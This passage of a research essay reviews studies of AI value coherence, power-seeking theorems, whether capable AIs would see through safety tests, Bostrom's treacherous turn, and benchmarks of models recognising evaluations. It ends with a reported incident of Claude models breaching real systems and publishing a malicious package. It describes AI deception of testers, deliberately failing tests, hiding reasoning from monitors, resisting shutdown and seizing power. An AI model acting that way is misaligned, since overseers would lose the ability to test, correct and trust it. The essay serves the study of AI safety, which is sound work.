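Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several internally consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. Their statistical model needed the equivalent of about four rankings for GPT-OSS 20B on the moral dilemmas, but only one for Gemma 4 31B. But it also needed nearly five to explain how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities. Populations are facts, so in that case the extra rankings probably reflect confusion rather than competing values.

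Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether preferences stay consistent when an outcome gets better. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the models met this standard in 59.5 percent of cases, and larger models did not reliably do better:

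| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of the three) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of the three) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped the GPT-5.4 models a lot but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The standard is strict, since a model fails if it picks one version 50 percent of the time and the next 48 percent. Most failures were small dips in a rising trend. When asked to compare two versions directly, the models chose the better one about 97 percent of the time.

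It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. But Wang and colleagues report that attempts in that study to motivate better work with these preferences had no reliable effect. An agent strongly guided by its preferences would presumably work harder for outcomes it preferred.

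### Random and systematic errors

Another way to look for a goal is to study how a system fails. If an AI competently pursues the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused AI should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, measured this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

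error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random.

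The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share of their error stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

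The LessWrong writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure is not what most people mean by incoherence. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the total error is. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02, and a better model has 0.005 of each. The better model has a tenth of the error and a quarter of the variance, but its error-incoherence is 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for the worse one. A superintelligence that almost never failed could score close to 100 percent. RobertM also thought the paper's summary overstated the evidence that larger models are less coherent.

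In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that their blog post had overstated some implications. They revised the post, which now describes the relationship between coherence and intelligence as "inconsistent". But they defended the measure, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall and that the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. They said an AI that schemed against its developers would fail consistently, so its errors would show up as bias. RobertM answered that a schemer could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it.

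Other critics focused on the finding about long reasoning, which the researchers consider their most robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear whoever answered them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the random errors have at least three causes, which need different fixes.

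The correlation between longer reasoning and more random errors looks solid for these mid-2025 models, but its cause is uncertain. The study is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the researchers needed tasks with a known right answer to measure bias. They acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals.

The preference studies and the error study don't contradict each other, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone with perfectly consistent tastes can still make careless arithmetic mistakes, and a calculator makes none but has no tastes. A model that gives circular answers in separate conversations hasn't lost anything yet, so to test the taxi argument directly, researchers would have to let an AI make a long series of real trades. They would then check whether the trades left it worse off, and whether it changed its preferences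 or just avoided those particular trades.

It might reasonably do neither. As another commenter on RobertM's post points out, becoming more coherent takes effort that an agent could use to get what it wants. If the agent is capable enough to absorb the losses from its incoherence, it can still beat a more coherent rival.

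## Whether any capable agent seeks resources and power

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could want almost anything. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, we can still predict part of what it will do, because the same few means are useful for nearly every goal. Omohundro's list of drives includes self-improvement, self-protection, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Bostrom's list is similar and adds better technology. Later writers mostly use the term "power", which covers nearly everything on both lists.

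*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the usual informal argument that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI with a harmful objective will have a reason to seek power by default. Some people object that humans want power because they evolved to want it, and AI systems did not evolve. Carlsmith answers that the argument doesn't rely on AI resembling humans. He has more sympathy for a version of the objection which says that human evolution involved no effort to prevent power-seeking, and that developers who make that effort might find it fairly easy to train away.

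### Three claims in one

Bostrom reasons that because certain means would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

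Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful, but an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice its other goals for power, just as most people who want money won't rob a bank. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and Thorstad thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

Defenders usually argue for the catastrophic claim by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning their goals will be undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that, by that definition, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned too. He argues that to threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people would lose. He accepts that simple systems learn the wrong goals. One agent trained to open chests with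 keys learned to collect keys instead, and it ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he thinks a system that has learned from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

But an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue that training could even strengthen a bad goal. An AI that expects its supervisors to penalize misconduct will behave well during training, whatever it wants. The high reward it earns then reinforces the goal that led it to behave well. Neither side has shown how often training produces goals bad enough for the catastrophic claim, so several researchers have looked for a proof that doesn't depend on the details of training.

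### Counting goals on a small map

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. In the paper's model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each one. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

One of their examples is a map with a shutdown state and two rooms. On its first move, the agent shuts down, goes left or goes right, and it can never undo this choice. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either one forever. The left room also has two spots, but the agent can stay only at the lower one. If it steps onto the upper one, it has to leave on the next move. Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward over an unlimited time, so the reward it collects on the way to a room doesn't matter.

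Thorstad gives some sample rewards for this map. The rows of the table contain the same five numbers in different places:

| Shutdown | Left, upper | Left, lower | Right, lower | Right, upper | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Shut down, for an average of 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Go right and stay at the upper spot, for 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Go left and alternate, for 2.5 |

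Of the 30 different ways to arrange these five numbers, going right is the single best choice in 12, going left in 9, and shutting down in 6. The other three are ties.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutting down is the only best choice under some arrangement of rewards, then after swapping the shutdown reward with the reward at the upper right, the agent should go right instead. Each arrangement that favors shutdown therefore has a partner that favors staying on, so a majority of arrangements can never favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements. When they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that whatever rewards you start with, at least as many arrangements favor the action as oppose it.

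The same swap works with the lower-right and lower-left spots, so each arrangement that favors shutdown has three partners. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use this kind of reasoning to prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the arrangements. The more places an agent can reach by staying on, the larger the share of arrangements that favor staying on. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

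Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, s, as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate, γ, is between 0 and 1, and a reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and γ is close to 1. Then shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. Either spot on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards.

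"Power" here means being able to reach more end states, which doesn't have to involve money, weapons or control over anybody. By the same theorem, a robot in a large room tends not to stay at the exact center forever, because there are many other places it could stand. Turner and colleagues prove that very patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but they only "conjecture" that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

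### From optimal agents to trained ones

In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But developers train an AI rather than picking its goal at random, and training rules out many possible goals.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training, and ask how many of these goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. One of their examples is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learns to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end fit the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent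 ignored it and ran to the end.

Now put the trained agent in a situation where it can reach none of the states it saw in training, and give it a choice between shutting down and continuing. Rewards for the new states made no difference in training, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. The argument from the map then applies again. If the agent can reach n states that it could keep revisiting, and it is patient enough to care about them, then at least

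n/(n + 1)

of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. With 9 such states the share is 90 percent, and with 99 it is 99 percent.

Patience matters because the agent has to get to those states first. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can stay forever. If γ is 0.9, staying there is worth nearly four times as much as a single immediate visit to an equally rewarding state. If γ is 0.5, staying is worth less than 0.5% as much as that visit, so the agent has little reason to set out.

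Krakovna and Kramar's stated assumptions include that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training data. Their argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which is doubtful. Consider a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a thousand examples. There are about 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets the thousand examples right gets nearly all the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, yet networks can learn to add from about this many examples. Training strongly favors some compatible functions over others, and it may favor some goals over others too.

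Turner later rejected this kind of counting as evidence about what training produces, and he now thinks he misdirected thousands of hours of work on power-seeking theorems. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives part of his reason, which is that a trained agent need not value its reward. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever processes led it to notice the trash and pick it up, and those processes need not include a wish for reward. A theorem about which policy maximizes a reward function therefore doesn't directly show what a system trained with that function will do. Turner still thinks the later theorems are informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, and he still worries about people who deliberately build agents and give them large projects.

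None of this proves that trained agents won't seek power. Turner's dissertation describes a way this could happen that doesn't rely on a counting argument. If staying alive and gathering resources help agents succeed at their training tasks, training may teach them to value those things directly. But that prediction depends on the tasks, which developers can change.

### What the count leaves out

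Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports a different step of the argument. People who worry about AI need to show that an AI would try to take control from humanity, but the theorem is more useful for answering the claim that we could simply switch off an AI that tried. An AI can resist shutdown because it wants to go on saving whales, so its resistance doesn't show that it would also try to take control.

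Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, and rearranging those goals on paper doesn't change them. In his example, he could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most arrangements of his values favor some crime. This doesn't put the old lady in any more danger, because his values come from his upbringing and moral sense, not a random draw. He adds that if the shutdown state were replaced with a large enough network of harmless states, most arrangements would favor those states instead.

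A defender can answer that we know much more about how people get their values than about how AI systems do, and that the theorem describes what to expect if we know nothing. That is a reasonable starting point, but what we should expect in that case is disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI called Sia and chooses her desires at random, drawing a separate number for how much she would like each way the world could turn out. He finds only a few biases, most of them modest.

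One is a bias toward leaving less to chance. Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, each of the other two is a coin flip between two outcomes, and all five outcomes are different. If the strengths of her desires for them follow a normal distribution, the certain option is best for her about 37 percent of the time, and each coin flip about 32 percent. This is because a single outcome is more likely than an average of two to be very good or very bad, and the best of three options is usually a very good one.

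Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and another toward choices that allow more choices later. But having more choices later usually means leaving more to chance now, and in an online discussion Gallow wrote that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He finds no general bias toward survival. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Gallow's conclusion that we should not give "better than even odds" to Sia promoting her own survival.

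The bias toward more choices could be large in some settings. If ten of Sia's plans begin with earning money and one does not, and each plan is equally likely to be her best, she should start by earning money in ten cases out of eleven. How often the bias is this large depends on how many worthwhile plans money makes possible.

Without counting goals, Clark defends the argument that an agent would seek to survive. Like Bostrom, he assumes the agent has a goal that takes time to achieve, so being shut down early would set that goal back. But he concedes that knowing only the direction of this effect gives "an incentive, not a prediction."

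Other philosophers question the concepts in the thesis. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although goal preservation is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists.

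### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much of the thesis survives these objections. He assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility over a finite number of final outcomes, not that it collects rewards as it moves around a map. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

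He then asks what an agent with random goals would do. He uses "random" to mean that we have no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another, that we can't rule out any set of preferences, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The answer depends on what "larger" means.

In the simplest case, one position offers everything that another does, plus something extra. Suppose one door leads to tea, and another leads to a choice between tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee takes the second door. An agent that prefers tea can get it through either door, so it picks at random. If half of all agents prefer coffee and half prefer tea, 75 percent take the second door. Tarsney proves that in such cases, an agent with random goals is always more likely than not to choose the position that offers more.

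In a stronger case, the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an agent that does nothing gets each of three outcomes with a probability of one-third. With more money, it could raise the probability of any one outcome to 50 percent, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes now wants the money and will take some risk to get it. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the money raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625, so it would accept almost a 20 percent chance of the worst outcome to get the money.

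Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Omohundro and Bostrom. Information the agent can get without giving anything up never takes away an option, since the agent can ignore it. Survival also seems to add options, because a living agent can usually do nothing, which has much the same effect as being dead. Tarsney therefore reaches a more favorable conclusion about survival than Gallow does. His argument requires some idealization, because if an agent cares whether it exists, being dead and being idle are different outcomes, and surviving no longer gives it every option that dying would.

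Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets that contain different outcomes, by asking whether one set would fit inside the other after relabeling the outcomes. If it fits with room to spare on every side, an agent with random goals is still more likely to choose the larger set. If it only just fits, having more options may make no difference. For example:

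| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Going down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Going down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

An agent with random goals is equally likely to go up or down, even though going down makes two lotteries available and going up only one. The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2.

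### Why no ranking by power is complete

Tarsney proves that there is no way to score every position for power such that agents with random goals usually choose the position with the higher score. Such a score would have let us make predictions about any decision.

His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first kind, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of one-third. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one of them to one-half, leaving each of the others at one-sixth. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while one that is hard to please values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0.

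| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent the one outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent the power to bring about the one outcome it likes. So even if we know nothing about *which* outcomes an agent likes, we need to know *how many* it likes to predict its choice. This remains true if we allow a tiny probability of every other set of preferences. Any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, would therefore give the wrong prediction for some population of agents.

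The claim "any capable agent seeks power" is therefore incomplete, just as "AIXI would do B" was incomplete without specifying AIXI's programming language. In many decisions, the agents' capability and rationality don't determine which option counts as more power. We also have to know something about how the agents got their goals.

### Absolute power and the gamble for it

In Tarsney's framework, no agent could improve on what he calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with this power can choose its favorite outcome, so the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent both assign absolute power the maximum value.

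No real agent could have absolute power, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is worth nearly as much as absolute power, because the expected utility of a position changes only gradually as the lotteries it offers change. We can therefore learn something about the finite cases close to absolute power by studying the limit, which we can't do with the singular limits in physics.

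Whether an agent would try for such power also depends on what it has to lose. Give its best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and yields absolute power, and failure brings the worst outcome. If the agent can be sure of a utility of s without trying, it gambles only if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 > s

which means only if p is greater than s. An agent already assured of 0.9 needs a chance of success above 90 percent, but an agent assured of 0.2 needs only a little over 20 percent. If winning would bring less than absolute power, both need better odds:

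| Utility without trying | Winning is worth 1 | Winning is worth 0.95 | Winning is worth 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | never tries |
| 0.2 | 20% | 21% | 24% |

Power therefore tempts the contented agent only if it is very nearly absolute. The penalty for failure matters too. If a failed attempt left the agent with 0.5 instead of 0, it would try for absolute power whenever its chance of success was above 80 percent.

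Greater intelligence affects this calculation mainly by raising the chance of success. How satisfied the agent already is depends instead on its goals and on how the world treats it. This is one reason why satisfying an AI's easily met preferences, as Redwood Research suggests, might help. But an AI that could take over with almost no risk would still have a reason to try unless it were almost completely satisfied or something in its goals counted against taking over.

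Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If future AI systems have many strong rivals, as people do now, even the most powerful will have nothing close to absolute power, and seeking power will be risky and mean giving up other things. He also leaves open when an agent that gains power takes it from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

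Tarsney says that developers may prove good at giving AI systems goals that make them uninterested in power, and he does not argue that real systems will have random goals. But he notes that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so a tendency can matter even if it is far from universal.

### Evidence from AI systems

The theorems describe incentives, but it takes experiments to find out whether a trained system responds to them. Clark reports that researchers have measured incentives to seek power in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), including some with more than one agent. He considers it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

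Thorstad tested a scenario from Stuart Russell on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best ones. In the scenario, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumors, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

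The answer is good evidence that a language model doesn't read such an instruction as literally as Russell's imaginary machine does. It is much weaker evidence about power-seeking, because the model was answering a hypothetical question with no tools and nothing to gain, and an AI that sought power would also have good reason to give that answer.

A better test would give an agent a long task and let it find extra money, computing power or access that it had no permission to use. Researchers could vary how much these would help with the task to see whether the agent takes more when more is useful, as the thesis predicts. They could also measure how much harm to other people it would take for the agent to stop.

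## "A superintelligence would see through that"

An experiment that leaves money or access within an AI's reach, to see whether it takes them, meets an objection that people raise against nearly every safety test: the AI will realize that it is a test. This is the see-through reply. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The safety measure works only while the agent believes something false, such as that a simulated office is real.
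2. People can see that the belief is false.
3. An agent smarter than people can see it too.
4. So the measure fails against such an agent.

Step 2 is ambiguous. The people who built the office know it is fake because they built it, but somebody who saw only what the agent sees might not know. Suppose a restaurant critic books under a false name, then orders and pays like anyone else. The critic's editor knows which diner is the critic, but the chef doesn't, and a more intelligent chef wouldn't either.

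The reply is strong when people could spot the deception from the agent's own evidence. If every email in the simulated office arrives exactly on the hour, and the clients live on streets that don't exist, a careful person would become suspicious. Relying on a smarter agent to miss the same clues would be a bad plan. An agent that is efficient relative to humans wouldn't predictably miss them because, as Arbital notes, it could learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use.

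The reply fails when the agent lacks the evidence, as the chef does, and when the measure never depended on the agent's ignorance. A bank teller who knows how the vault's time lock works still can't open the vault before nine. Perhaps a superintelligence would find another way in, but that is a claim about what the agent can do, and it needs its own argument.

### How much the evidence can reveal

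Bayes' rule says how an agent should change its mind about whether it is in a test:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, in a test) / P(observation, in real use)

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that it is being tested. If everything it observes is equally likely in a test and in real use, the odds stay even, no matter how many observations it makes or how intelligent it is. But if it notices something 20 times more likely in a test, the odds become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent. If it then notices something 5 times more likely in real use, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

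The starting odds matter too. An agent that expected only one in a thousand of its tasks to be a test would put the probability of a test at about 2 percent after seeing the 20-to-1 clue.

Greater intelligence helps an agent find clues that it is being tested and judge how strong they are. This is a serious problem for testers, who can check that they see no clues themselves but can't be sure that a smarter agent would see none. For example, it might notice that the typing errors in a test's emails are too evenly spread. But developers can also get better at making tests realistic, so whether agents can recognize tests as both sides improve depends on which side improves faster.

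### From noticing to acting

An agent that wants what its developers want has no use for knowing that it is being tested. The reply that a superintelligence would see through a test therefore assumes that the agent has some aim its developers would block, and that assumption needs a separate argument, such as the one about power-seeking. The reply also assumes that the agent can use what it has noticed, which requires behaving differently in tests for as long as they last without giving itself away.

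Often an agent will be unsure whether it is in a test. Suppose that misbehaving would gain it G in real use and cost it L in a test. It then does better to misbehave only if

P(real use) / P(test) > L / G

If the agent thinks a test and real use are equally likely, it behaves well as long as it has more to lose than to gain. If it thinks real use is 20 times as likely as a test, it misbehaves unless the possible loss is at least 20 times the possible gain.

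Tests can restrain an agent that knows everything about them except when they will happen. A chef who knows that critics visit, but not when, has a reason to cook well every night. The chef has no false belief to see through. But a critic's excellent dinner is little evidence of how the chef would cook if critics stopped coming.

### Dreamland

The see-through reply can also weaken arguments that AI is dangerous. By the power-seeking theorem, most arrangements of an agent's rewards favor staying on, because shutdown is only one state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything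 the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards favor going there.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers could make AI systems safe by teaching them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see through the ruse, because the states in Dreamland are all much alike. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for the second answer. But if agents would treat Dreamland much like a single shutdown state, then we can't infer what they will prefer from the number of states, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown depends on that inference.

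Suppose the outside world has 10 places where an agent could stay forever, and Dreamland has 990. If each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be an agent's favorite, 99 percent of patient agents go to Dreamland. If they see all of Dreamland as one place, only 1 in 11 goes there and the rest stay outside. That restores the original conclusion, but only because we still count the outside places separately. If the agents see those as one place too, half of them go to Dreamland.

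A defender can reasonably say that the outside places differ in ways that matter to most goals, since some contain more money or more paperclips, while one imaginary sheep is as good as another. This is probably true of many goals, but it is a claim about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without any such claim.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the see-through reply. Some critics of his case for AI risk suggested keeping an AI in a closed, simulated environment, testing it repeatedly, and releasing it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI "of sufficient intelligence" may realize that behaving well is the way to get out. It would cooperate while it was weak and reveal its goals only "when it no longer matters whether we find out." He called this change the treacherous turn.

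Bostrom described several variations. The AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that nobody worries about how capable it has become. If it suspects that its programmers are secretly watching its internal workings, it might adjust its thinking. It might even let them shut it down if it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom acknowledged that there may be a moment after an AI realizes deception would help it and before it hides the thought, but he warned that this moment could be very short.

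The treacherous turn requires everything that the see-through reply requires. The AI must recognize the tests, want something its developers would block, and be able to keep pretending to cooperate until it is strong enough to win.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer that burns unseen in a forest fire. Atheists argue that it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little to judge, because God may have reasons that are beyond us. Both Bostrom and the sceptical theists accept how things seem, but deny that we can infer from this how they are. In Bostrom's case, an AI that seems safe may not be, because a superintelligence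 could be following a long-term plan that we can't understand.

Critics of sceptical theism say that, if it were true, someone who found an injured child in the woods would have no idea whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve some greater good. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn has a similar consequence, though only for our beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps one already does. He mentions Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz show, which might have been hiding its intelligence until people began using it in hospitals.

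Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd and we should keep trusting careful tests. On this view, Bostrom's doubt resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct but rightly ignored by everyone in daily life. The other is that Bostrom is right but doesn't go far enough, and people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive them. Danaher asks both sides to say how probable a scenario must be before it deserves this much weight.

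### Can good behavior still count as evidence?

The comparison with Hume leaves out motive. The sun has no reason to rise only while we are watching, but a job applicant has a reason to be polite at the interview. Employers can still learn about applicants by giving less weight to politeness at interviews and more to what former colleagues say.

Good behavior also rules out some possibilities. Suppose that before a series of tests, a developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance an AI is safe, a 30 percent chance it is dangerous and doesn't hide it, and a 10 percent chance it is dangerous and hides it perfectly. The AI then passes every test.

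| The AI is | Before the tests | Chance of passing | After the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 100% | 84% |
| Dangerous, and doesn't hide it | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Dangerous, and hides it | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The tests were useful because they lowered the chance that the AI is dangerous from 40 percent to 16 percent. But a safe AI is still six times as likely as a dangerous one that hides its intentions, just as it was before the tests, and more tests of the same kind would never change that ratio. If a dangerous AI that tried to hide would slip up half the time, however, the chance that the AI is dangerous and hiding it would fall to about 8 percent. How strongly good behavior counts as evidence of safety therefore depends on how well the AI could have faked it, which researchers can study.

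This also answers the worry about Watson. Watson was good at quiz questions, but nobody had reason to think it could model its testers and plan around them. Danaher could reply that a deceptive AI would want us to think so. But if these abilities develop gradually, some systems will recognize tests before they are good at hiding that they do, and this seems to have happened. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, remarked during a test that someone might have inserted a sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

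That reply gets weaker as models improve. It gives people a reason to trust tests of systems that are bad at concealment, but Bostrom was writing about systems that would be good at it.

### How often models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI. From the answers, they calculated the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

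The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's models, the newest did best:

| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

An earlier study that Li and colleagues build on found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of AI agents at work.

These results support the claim that a superintelligence would see through many existing tests, and all the companies have since released stronger models. But many of the tests were ordinary benchmarks, which look like exams, so the scores don't show that models would recognize a test with few clues. The models also often mistook real use for a test. In a separate experiment, six models judged records of real coding work to be tests about half the time.

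Recognizing obvious tests doesn't take much intelligence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in every model tested, whatever its size, researchers could use the model's internal activity to tell tests from real use with a score above 0.7. This worked to some extent even on models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they wonder about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. They also assumed that the models answered honestly. Other researchers have looked at what models write while they work. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of its runs in one set of safety tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are minimums, because a model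 can suspect a test without mentioning it. In a June 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

### Models that mistook the real world for a test

An agent that is good at recognizing tests should also be good at recognizing when it is not in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

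In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside computers installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized this was wrong, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without other context, and asked whether they came from a real system. Anthropic ran a similar test for an unreleased research model involved in another case.

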